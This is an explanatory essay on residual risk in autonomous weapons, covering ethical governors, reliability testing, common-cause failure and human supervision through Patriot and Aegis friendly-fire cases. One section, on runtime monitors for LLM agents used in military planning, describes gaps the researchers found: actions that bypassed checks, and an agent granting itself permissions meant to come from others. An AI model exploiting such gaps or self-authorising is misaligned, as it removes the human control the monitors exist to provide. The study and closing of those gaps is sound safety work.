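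Finding a release point is easier than judging whether an attack's military value justifies the harm. For that judgement, the governor relies on ratings from 1 to 5 that people enter before the mission. When the governor allowed the attack despite the danger to the taxi, it applied a judgement its designers had already made about a convoy and a taxi they had placed there themselves. On a real mission, an officer might rate convoys as a 2 in the morning. By noon, this convoy might be the last supply line of a brigade under siege, or the two sides might have agreed a ceasefire. The value of the attack would have changed, but the rating would still be 2. Somebody also has to decide whether two deaths count as "low" damage.

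Lawyers disagree about how much this matters. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that autonomous weapons are not unlawful merely because nobody has found a way to quantify the final weighing of lives against military advantage. Another post on the blog argues that the weapon doesn't have to do the weighing, because a commander can judge before launch whether its possible attacks would be proportionate. That argument is strong for a short mission against ships on an otherwise empty sea, but much weaker for a road with water company lorries on it, where the commander would need to foresee every combination of target and bystander.

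Arkin concedes more limits than some critics suggest. In the UNODA essay, Arkin admits that ethical rules tend to be abstract, open to interpretation and often in conflict in particular cases. The essay put any battlefield use of such software "a decade or two away". At the 2014 meeting in Geneva, Arkin did not claim to have a solution ready for the field, described the research as "baby-steps", and supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards. For the hard cases, Arkin proposes "bounded morality", which means using such weapons only in narrow situations where a machine does not need a human's full moral abilities. Arkin also expects that machines could eventually break the laws of war less often than soldiers do.

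The reply is reasonable, but it changes the governor's role. If commanders send the weapon only to places with few civilians and unmistakable targets, much of the protection comes from their choice of place. The governor then guards against the rarer mistakes that remain, and a geofence could prevent some of those.

### Who writes the rules

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias objects to the comparison with Watt's steam engine. The owner of a steam engine wants it to run at a safe speed, so the governor never works against the owner's interests. An army wants to win, and a governor that really applied the laws of war would sometimes favour the enemy. Matthias argues that this conflict of interest makes effective control impossible in the proposed design. He also argues that moral behaviour involves conscience and dissent as well as correcting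 deviations from a standard. A soldier can refuse an order because the rules themselves are wrong, but the governor can block only attacks that break the rules it was given.

In *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), Matthias added that the military writes its own rules of engagement in secret and that these rules can contradict one another. His example came from rules for the Kosovo conflict that Arkin had quoted in a book. One rule protected civilians and civilian objects, but another made enemy aircraft legitimate targets when they flew over enemy territory, which Matthias read as including airliners.

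In principle, the governor's design resolves that contradiction. It checks prohibitions before obligations, so the rule protecting civilian objects would take precedence. But the outcome still depends on how accurately the perception software labels the aircraft. If the software labels it "enemy aircraft" rather than civilian, the prohibition does not apply and the second rule calls for an attack.

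Secrecy is harder to deal with. Matthias asked who, apart from a few developers, would read the code and confirm that it applies the stated rules. He proposed that independent third parties should build such modules under public control. Armies are unlikely to publish the exact conditions under which their weapons hold fire, because an enemy could exploit them, for instance by gathering in cemeteries. Outside inspectors with security clearance could still examine the code and test it on cases that the developers had never seen. This would make it harder for an army to install looser rules than it advertises, though it would not make the governor capable of moral judgement.

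Arkin's 2017 essay answers much of this, though it does not address it by name. Arkin writes that robots are not moral agents and are unlikely to become so soon. To roboticists, "autonomy" means only that people have delegated decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand. On this view, the governor enforces rules that states have already agreed, and the moral judgement stays with the people who made them. Arkin also calls formal verification "crucial" for ensuring that a machine behaves as intended. A proof that the code applies its rules would address part of Matthias's worry about secret code, but not the worry about who chooses the rules.

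This defence is sound but limited, and accepting it means giving up the idea of an artificial conscience. Sharkey compares such a device to a thermostat that a court orders a negligent care home owner to install. The thermostat protects the residents, but nobody would call it ethical. If the owner can change the setting, the residents' safety depends on the owner again. The governor has a similar weakness, because the switch on each rule also lets operators override it. The stored laws of war are better protected, since changing them takes special permission with two keys, but the same army might hold both.

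### Monitors for software agents

Armed forces are now adopting agents built on large language models for staff work such as planning supply routes. These agents, which do not fire weapons, read messages, plan steps and request actions through other software, so a monitor can check each request before it takes effect. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor and its tests in simulation, mainly on evacuating wounded soldiers and moving supplies.

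The monitor's rules cover where something may go, what has to happen first and what a document contains. The monitor also records earlier steps, because a series of requests can break a rule even when each one looks harmless. For example, a medical aircraft may lawfully display a protective emblem, and an aircraft may lawfully carry ammunition, but a single aircraft must not do both. The 2009 governor evaluated each proposed attack on the evidence available at the time, so it could not connect a series of steps in this way.

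In the tests, the rules caught the violations they were written for. An independent checking program, given the rules about time and order, raised alarms at exactly the same points as the monitor. This is good evidence that software can quickly apply written military rules to an AI agent's actions. It is weaker evidence that software can catch violations nobody had thought of, because Kekatos and colleagues wrote both the rules and the test cases. They warn that such a test makes the rules look better than they are.

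They also looked for ways around their own monitor and found some. Certain actions could produce a forbidden result without passing through the relevant check, and the agent could grant itself a permission that it was supposed to get from someone else. The researchers closed these gaps but could not promise that there were no others. A weapon's designers would likewise have to show that every command capable of releasing a bomb passes through the governor, and that the software proposing an attack cannot also supply the commander's authorisation.

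## How much risk remains when safeguards are combined

Even a control programme that no command can bypass will make mistakes. It is still worth having because the weapon then causes unintended harm only when two programmes fail on the same attack. Residual risk, the chance of harm that remains with all safeguards in place, therefore depends on how often the programmes fail together.

Suppose the drone's learning system picks a wrong target in one attack out of 100, and the control programme misses one wrong target out of 100. If the failures are independent, so that one gives no hint of the other, the drone carries out a wrongful attack this often:

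1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000

Now suppose a tenth of the learning system's failures also defeat the control programme, perhaps because both use the same camera and dust has covered the lens. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that defeats several protective layers at once. The sum then has two parts:

- Failures with a shared cause: 1/100 × 1/10 = 0.001
- Failures that coincide by chance: 1/100 × 9/10 × 1/100 = 0.00009
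- Total: 0.00109, or about one in 900

The control programme still prevents almost nine in ten wrongful attacks. But the remaining risk is 11 times the first estimate, and shared causes account for over 90 per cent of it, so making the control programme more accurate barely reduces it.

| Design | Wrongful attacks |
|---|---|
| As above | One in 920 |
| Control programme misses ten times fewer targets | One in 990 |
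| Half as many failures with a shared cause | One in 1,680 |

A control programme that relies on the network's labels repeats nearly all of the network's misidentifications, so the risk from perception errors stays close to one in 100.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Engineers can remove some shared causes of failure by giving the control programme its own camera and computer. In 1978 computer scientists proposed going further with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side and the system uses the majority answer, on the theory that different people make different mistakes. Swedish State Railways used a cautious form of this around Gothenburg, running two programs and turning signals red whenever the programs disagreed. A weapon could similarly hold fire when its programs disagree.

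Knight and Leveson tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each independently wrote a program that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a trusted 28th program.

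The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many, and eight failed together on two of them.

Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others considered only one of the two angles, zero and 180 degrees, that put three points on a straight line. Neither mistake came from the specification, which the researchers had corrected after an earlier experiment. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and the program written by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of these shared faults.

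The experiment covered one problem and programs of about 1,000 lines at most, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not hold for other programs. It also did not show that extra versions are useless. Some supporters of the method attacked the paper, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Other researchers' experiments had similar results. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) summarized them in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* and concluded that separate versions do make a system more reliable, but by much less than if the versions failed independently.

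They also explained that programs can fail together, even when their developers copied nothing from each other and the programs share no equipment, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two recognition programs never err on clear scenes, which make up 98 per cent of the total, and each errs half the time on the dusty 2 per cent. Each program then fails on one scene in 100. Both fail on a quarter of the dusty scenes, or one scene in 200 overall. That is 50 times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. Adding a second camera and a second network would not fix this if dust hides the same marks from both cameras.

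Cost used to limit N-version programming, because ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. Ten versions from the same model may well share more mistakes than ten written by different people, so an army should count how often the versions fail together before relying on their majority vote.

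### A checker that might be perfect

There is one case in which engineers may multiply. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, paired an ordinary program, which presumably contains faults, with one so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may plausibly be perfect. The second program either never fails or has some flaw. In the worst case, a flawed checker fails every time the main program does, so the pair fails no more often than:

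main program's failure rate × chance that the checker is flawed

In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues multiply the chance that the main software fails by the chance that its checker is flawed, and treat the product as a conservative bound on the chance that both fail together. For example, a drone's main software might try to leave the permitted area on one flight in 100. If engineers have proved the geofence program correct and put the chance of a remaining flaw at one in 100, the bound is one flight in 10,000. The calculation requires a checker simple enough that it could plausibly be perfect, so it works for a program that checks a boundary on a map but not for one that tells a fuel truck from a water truck.

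### What a clean test record shows

An army could instead estimate the remaining risk directly, by testing the complete weapon and counting wrongful attacks. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*pn*). This falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

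| Rate to be shown | Trials without a failure | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 3 days |
| One in 900 | 2,700 | 27 days |
| One in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300 days |

The trials have to resemble the attacks the weapon will make, with dust, snow and civilian traffic in the same proportions. They also have to be independent of one another, which 30,000 flights past the same ten lorries would not be. Ignoring even slight correlations between trials can, in the worst case, produce dangerously optimistic claims about reliability, according to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022).

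The army would have to show that the learning system and the control programme fail independently before it could multiply their separate failure rates. If it could multiply them, it could test each one 300 times to show that each fails less than once in 100, which would take 600 trials in total instead of 30,000. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated how large the error can be when independence is wrongly assumed. Suppose each version of a program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in ten million hours. Testers could run them for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would estimate a joint failure rate hundreds of times too low.

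Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, were concerned with aircraft, where the standard is extremely high. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running 10,000 copies at once should expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Weapons seldom have to meet such a standard. Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because the sophisticated technology needed for protection from the enemy conflicts with the simple designs needed for protection from the system's own faults. A rate of one in 900 is high enough to measure on a test range.

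That result holds only while the weapon stays the same. Jackson and colleagues note that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are as safe as human drivers, and that any change to the code would invalidate the evidence. If the army retrains the drone's network every week and runs 100 trials a day, no version gets more than 700 trials. Even if the drone passed all 700, they would show, with the same confidence, only that its failure rate is below about one in 230.

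Repairs count as changes too, and engineers who rely on behaviour alone must run the program for a long time again to find out whether a repair has added a worse fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites an argument that, after fixing a fault found by a failed test, it is more cautious to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to restart the count from zero.

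Debugging helps less the longer it continues, because the faults that appear often are found and fixed first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, testers ran the program almost 12 times as long to get from the 40th failure to the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

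### Credit for what engineers already know

The 3/*n* rule ignores what engineers already know about a design before they test it, which is usually something. Later researchers have found careful ways to use that knowledge. The method in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) lets an assessor state a limited belief, such as "I am 80 per cent confident that this fails less than once in 100,000 attacks". It then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with that belief and the test results.

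With no failures in *n* trials, their formula gives a confidence of

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the failure rate the assessor believes in, and *p* is the rate to be shown. An assessor who is 80 per cent confident of one in 100,000 needs about 17,000 trials to become 95 per cent confident of one in 10,000, and one who starts at 90 per cent needs about 8,000. ("Confidence" here means a degree of belief, which is not quite what it means in the 3/*n* rule.)

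This is a real saving, but the assessor has to justify the 80 per cent, or the result rests on opinion. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest that the justification could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. The geofence is a good candidate, unlike the drone's image network.

Test results from old conditions can also provide some evidence about safety in new ones. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that has driven safely through the winter and will now drive in summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous. In their example, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 in summer. Most of the evidence's value is lost even though the car, its software and the city have not changed. In war,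 an enemy might repaint its lorries, which gives assessors reason to doubt that next month will be no more dangerous than this one.

Updates are the harder case, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave them to future work. Meanwhile, an army can limit the risk it takes when it has little evidence that a system is safe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which operators use a system sparingly at first and expand its use as its record of safe operation grows. For a weapon, staged deployment requires somebody to find out whether each strike was right.

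The number of trials is less of an obstacle now that computers can run millions of simulated attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept this but point out that doubt remains about the simulator and the program that judges the answers. They also correct readers who thought they had claimed a fixed limit on how dependable a system can be shown to be. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for tests.

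### Two theories of accidents

These sums treat a weapon as two programs with known failure rates. Sociologists who study accidents look at whole organisations, and they disagree about how safe hazardous technology can be. Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, published in 1984, holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Complex means that parts affect one another in ways operators cannot see, and tightly coupled means that there is no slack, so trouble in one part immediately reaches the next. High reliability theory holds that good organisation can make very hazardous technology extremely safe. Its supporters point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which have fewer accidents than one might expect.

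UNIDIR leans towards Perrow's view on autonomous weapons. Carrier crews stay safe through constant attention and practice, but an autonomous weapon operates away from its crew, so even a careful crew may not notice that something is wrong. Safety also competes with other aims. A commander may prefer radio silence to a link that would let an operator stop the weapon, and may not want the weapon to be too predictable because the enemy could exploit its predictability.

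These are good reasons to expect accidents, but calling accidents "inevitable" does not establish how often they will happen. Perrow's theory is consistent with one accident in 100 attacks or one in a million. The theory is more useful as advice on design, because engineers can loosen the coupling. For example, making the drone circle once and look at the truck from another side before attacking gives a second chance to notice the water company's name.

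### Safeguards that cause accidents

UNIDIR also argues that redundancy, meaning spare parts and backups, can itself cause accidents. Each added part can fail or interact unexpectedly with the rest of the system, and makes the system harder to understand.

A protective function can itself kill people, as MCAS did on Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. This software pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a similar failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. The software did what its designers had specified,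 so this was an oversight and not a coding error. Boeing later made MCAS compare both sensors and limited how often it could act.

At least one similar story involves weapons. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) about two navy pilots on a training flight, one of whom meant to fire a dummy missile at the other. A simple automatic function detected that the chosen missile tube was blocked and switched to another, which held a live missile. The same function would have been helpful in combat. Nolan had heard the story from Nancy Leveson, who worked on the 27-program experiment, and gave no date or place, so it is only an anecdote.

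MCAS and the tube selector could both take action themselves. A control programme that can only block attacks is much safer to add, because it cannot start one. The ethical governor could also change the weapon or the release point, so a fault there could turn a harmless attack into a harmful one. Blocking can also be dangerous in a defensive weapon, because a control programme that wrongly stops a Patriot from firing would leave people as unprotected as those in the barracks at Dhahran.

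Safeguards also change how people behave. UNIDIR cites evidence that people take more risks when they feel protected. If the control programme cuts wrongful attacks from one in 100 to one in 900, and the army responds by making nine times as many attacks, the number of wrongful attacks stays the same.

### Putting the argument in writing

Engineers can make such assumptions explicit in a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For the drone, the main claim might be that fewer than one attack in 900 is wrongful. One of the smaller claims would be that no more than a tenth of the network's failures get past the control programme, and that figure would need evidence.

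Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for such arguments for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. They list over a dozen "defeaters", or reasons a claim might not hold, for an argument that relies on a monitor. This table applies five of them to the drone.

| Defeater | What it could mean for the drone |
|---|---|
| Monitor and main sensor have too much in common | Both rely on satellite positions, and one false signal misleads them |
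| Monitor is too slow | The check finishes after the charge has gone off |
| Monitor is overzealous | It blocks so many attacks that the crew switches it off |
| Tests do not cover all the conditions in which the monitor must work | Nobody tested it in snow |
| Monitor is out of date | Its limits suit the old network's scores, not the new one's |

For the first defeater, they recommend using different kinds of input data and separate computers, or else allowing for some dependence in the calculation, as the one that gave one in 900 does. They also mention two things the monitor template leaves out: what an adversary might do and how people take over when the monitor fails. A car maker might treat these as special cases, but a weapon will meet an adversary on every mission.

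A safety case, like a proof, could have forced somebody to write down the Patriot's eight-hour limit, and it would also have required evidence that crews would keep to it. But the people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe, so reviewers who are paid to look for reasons the argument could be wrong are as important as the format.

### Not zero, hard to measure, perhaps acceptable

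Critics of autonomous weapons sometimes treat three different claims about residual risk as the same claim: that it cannot be zero, that nobody can measure it well, and that nothing can make it acceptable.

The evidence strongly supports the first claim as applied to a complete weapon. Engineers may eliminate certain errors from certain programs, but no proof covers battlefield conditions such as dust, decoys and forgotten lorries. The claim does little to set autonomous weapons apart from other means of fighting, because artillery and human soldiers also cause harm by mistake.

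The second claim is true only in some conditions. An army can measure a failure rate of one in 100, and probably one in 1,000, if the software is frozen and the tests match the place where the weapon will be used. It cannot do so if the network changes every week or during a flight, or if the enemy keeps inventing new disguises. Testing cannot measure very low rates, such as one in a billion, for any weapon.

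The statistics do not support the third claim. Regulators accept risks that they cannot fully measure, and *Design for validation* cites the Airbus A320 as an example. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the aircraft even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software. The paper calls the certification premature, but whether the software could be fully verified was a separate question from whether to certify the aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini likewise treat acceptable risk as a social and political decision, which engineers should inform but cannot settle by claiming more than their evidence supports.

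That decision requires comparing the weapon with what it would replace. A moderately reliable surgical robot can be worth using if human surgeons fail more often at the same task. A drone with frozen software that hits a wrong target once in 900 attacks may be better or worse than the artillery it replaces. An army cannot tell which from 2,700 flawless trials of the drone, because nobody has counted the artillery's mistakes in the same way.

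## Human supervision and the operational cost of errors

When armies cannot remove all the risk from a weapon, they usually rely on a person to catch its mistakes. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) distinguishes three degrees of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack. A supervised weapon attacks unless a person intervenes. With a fully autonomous weapon, nobody can spot an error in time to correct it.

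A supervisor needs enough time, a working link to the weapon, accurate information about events and a willingness to overrule the weapon's choices. Suppose the drone selects a truck from 200 metres away and flies at 20 metres a second, so it will hit the truck in ten seconds. The picture takes one second to reach the operator, who needs three seconds to notice it and four to examine it. The order to stop takes another second to reach the drone, which leaves one second to spare. If the operator is watching another drone and looks across two seconds late, the order will arrive too late to save the driver.

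Jamming can cut the link between the operator and the weapon, and the ten drones that Kokhanovskyy described never had one. A wrong classification is harder to notice than a lost link. If the software mistakes a water truck for a fuel truck and the screen shows only "fuel truck, 0.94", the operator has nothing to check the label against. Live video is better because the operator might see the water company's name on the truck, unless dust covers it.

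Even a supervisor with good information may defer to the machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, in severe cases even against contrary evidence. Lack of time is not the only cause. The paper cites the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Officials had years to question whether so many of them were stealing.

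### Eleven engagements in Iraq

The Patriot, the air defence system that failed at Dhahran in 1991, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each launch, and in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two destroyed friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

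On 23 March a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado fighter-bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules allowed crews to fire at such missiles in self-defence, and this crew had about a minute to decide. The crew fired and killed both airmen. Inquiries found failures on all sides, according to New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026). The Tornado's transponder had not identified it as friendly, and the battery lacked equipment that might have prevented the attack.

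Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Some accounts count this incident and report three friendly-fire cases in 12 engagements (25 per cent), while Hawley reports two in 11 (18 per cent).

After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. About a week later, a radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) attributes this false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker,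 found no ballistic missile, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed its pilot.

Hawley's 2007 report describes the F/A-18 as misclassified as a ballistic missile, but the later account suggests that the Patriot detected something that was not there, rather than misreading an aircraft. In that account, a safeguard that commanders had improvised a few days earlier turned an order to get ready into an order to fire.

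### Boredom and panic

Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, wrote a paper in 1992 urging caution about automatic mode. According to Hawley, one of the Army's investigators later said the paper had predicted everything that happened to the Patriot in 2003.

The general in charge of Army air defence asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that armies should not expect crews to stay alert, because people are poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right. They lose track of the situation, and when something goes wrong they do not have time to catch up.

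Better software makes this problem worse because operators see fewer mistakes. Suppose an operator reviews five proposed attacks a day. If one in 100 is wrong, the operator sees a mistake about every three weeks. If a control programme reduces the error rate to one in 900, the operator sees one about every six months and may change jobs before seeing a second.

Hawley also blames the Army's training. After the Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army gave operators less training and staffed the crews with less experienced people. Instructors drilled them in fixed routines, in a culture of "trusting the system without question". Tests had already shown that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but the training did not cover this. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. Kahn and colleagues give this some support,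 noting that in some of the 2003 incidents the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

The Army later added checks on firing decisions and taught crews to question the Patriot's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was not much longer than before, and that similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### Faults that began with the contractor

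In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) places the cause much earlier, in the "waterfall" method of buying software. The military lists its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and soldiers try it only near the end, when it is too expensive to change much. Hawley told Ding about an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army had already paid for the panel, so soldiers had to use it.

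In 2003 the Patriot's equipment for telling friend from foe performed poorly, as it had in training exercises. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it "remains puzzled" why nobody had pushed through a proper fix. Ding attributes this to the people who knew about the fault having too little influence on the people who wrote the software. Ding argues that more training would not have helped much, because even an expert crew would have had little time and poor information for deciding whether to overrule the machine.

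These accounts overlap more than they conflict. Hawley also traces the shootdowns to decisions that designers and software engineers made years before, and Ding relies heavily on Hawley's evidence. But they differ on what to fix first. Ding's account better explains the Tornado shootdown, because testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles and nobody had corrected the problem. Hawley's account better explains the F/A-18 shootdown. Commanders invented the standby procedure during the war, so no consultation with soldiers in the 1980s could have tested it. The procedure needed an officer who understood what automatic mode would do once a launcher was ready.

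Ding's positive example is flight-planning software that the US Air Force's own developers built with constant advice from users. When it began to fail under the load during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the developers repaired it within 12 hours. This is a good result, but it comes from one operation and from software that does not control weapons. Frequent updates to a weapon would also weaken its test record, but soldiers can still try out designs before testers start counting failures.

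### The Navy's more sceptical crews

The US Navy's Aegis system does much the same job from ships as the Army's Patriot does from land. Kahn and colleagues compare how the two services use them.

| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Most automated setting | Fires unless a person stops it | Fires unless a person stops it |
| Usual practice | Automatic by default, under guidance from 2002 | Several sailors help to identify each contact |
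| Control over automation | One mode for identifying targets | Separate rules that crews can switch on singly or together |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system | Expect friend-or-foe equipment to fail |

The Navy's approach appears safer, but it did not prevent the worst accident involving either system. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off, but the crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported that it was descending towards them.

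Kahn and colleagues conclude that Aegis worked correctly and that people under stress misread it. Ding adds that the display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending, so sailors had to compare successive readings themselves during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems, had argued during development for an indicator of climb or descent, but lost the argument.

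Another Aegis ship made a similar mistake a month after Kahn and colleagues published their comparison. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The first crew ejected before the missile reached them, and the second missile narrowly missed the other jet. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and that the Gettysburg's crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

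The ship's friend-or-foe system was also not working, and the sailors on duty did not know, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Training people to doubt their equipment helps little if they aren't told that it has failed.

### What happened over Kuwait

New Lines Magazine treated another case of friendly fire as a warning about AI. At the start of March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew ejected safely. The US command in the region said Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake during an Iranian attack. The magazine suspected a Kuwaiti Patriot system and asked whether the system's software had failed to recognise friendly aircraft, but acknowledged that the public might never learn whether software or people were at fault.

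Later evidence suggests that the Patriot was not responsible. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Kuwaiti pilot accidentally downs three US F-15s over Kuwait* (2026), reported that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles. Iranian drones had entered Kuwaiti airspace shortly before, and one had killed six American service members. Janes, the defence publisher, said the claim that a single fighter was responsible was uncorroborated. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, describes a video, probably genuine but unconfirmed, in which an F/A-18 and a burning F-15E are close enough to appear in the same frame. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that one accidental launch was conceivable but three were not.

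No public evidence shows that software played any part in this incident. If the newspaper's sources are right, a pilot attacked three friendly aircraft in a row while close enough to see them, which would make this a case of human error and a poor argument against automation. No one has reported a role for software in the loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 either. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that another American aircraft had targeted it by mistake.

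### One fault in every weapon

People make mistakes, but they seldom all make the same one on the same afternoon. Scharre's main concern is that identical weapons can. If a flaw makes one autonomous weapon attack the wrong things, every weapon with that software may do so under the same conditions, and each could continue until it runs out of ammunition. The number of wrongful attacks before anyone intervenes is roughly:

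weapons × attacks per hour × share of attacks that are wrong × hours until somebody stops them

Suppose 500 reusable drones each make two attacks an hour, and a change in the enemy's camouflage makes one attack in ten wrongful. If commanders take three hours to notice and recall the drones, the drones will make 300 wrongful attacks. If commanders take 15 minutes, the drones will make 25. A single gun crew with the same rates of attack and error would probably make at most one in three hours.

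An average failure rate does not show this difference. A rate of one wrongful attack in 900 could mean occasional, isolated mistakes, or 300 wrongful attacks among 270,000 carried out in one afternoon.

Scharre sees human approval of each attack as a natural fail-safe, because an operator who notices the first mistake can prevent the second. That is an advantage, but a fault shared by many systems can mislead their operators too. After the Gettysburg incident, the US Navy found that the friend-or-foe software problem affected ships across the fleet, so the crew of any of those ships might have been misled in the same way. TWZ reports that the Navy has spent over $55 million correcting Aegis faults since then.

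### Programs that react to each other

Two programs can also cause harm together when each works as intended. In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to set their prices for a book about the biology of flies. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's price, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first seller's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, until the book cost more than $23 million.

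Two armies could create a similar loop if each programmed its patrol drones to answer fire with slightly heavier fire. Engineers can test their own drones thoroughly, but not against an enemy's secret software. The exchange might escalate within seconds, before either side's commanders understood what had started it. Scharre lists unintended escalation in a crisis as one possible result of an autonomous weapon's failure.

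Financial markets have a partial remedy for this problem. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive American share prices down steeply within minutes. An exchange's software then paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Opposing armies have no shared authority that can pause both sides, but each can program its own weapons to stop after a set number of shots and wait for a person.

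### The price of holding fire

After the second shootdown in 2003, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, forbade the batteries to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to request permission. Hawley writes that the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat, and that the troops were lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

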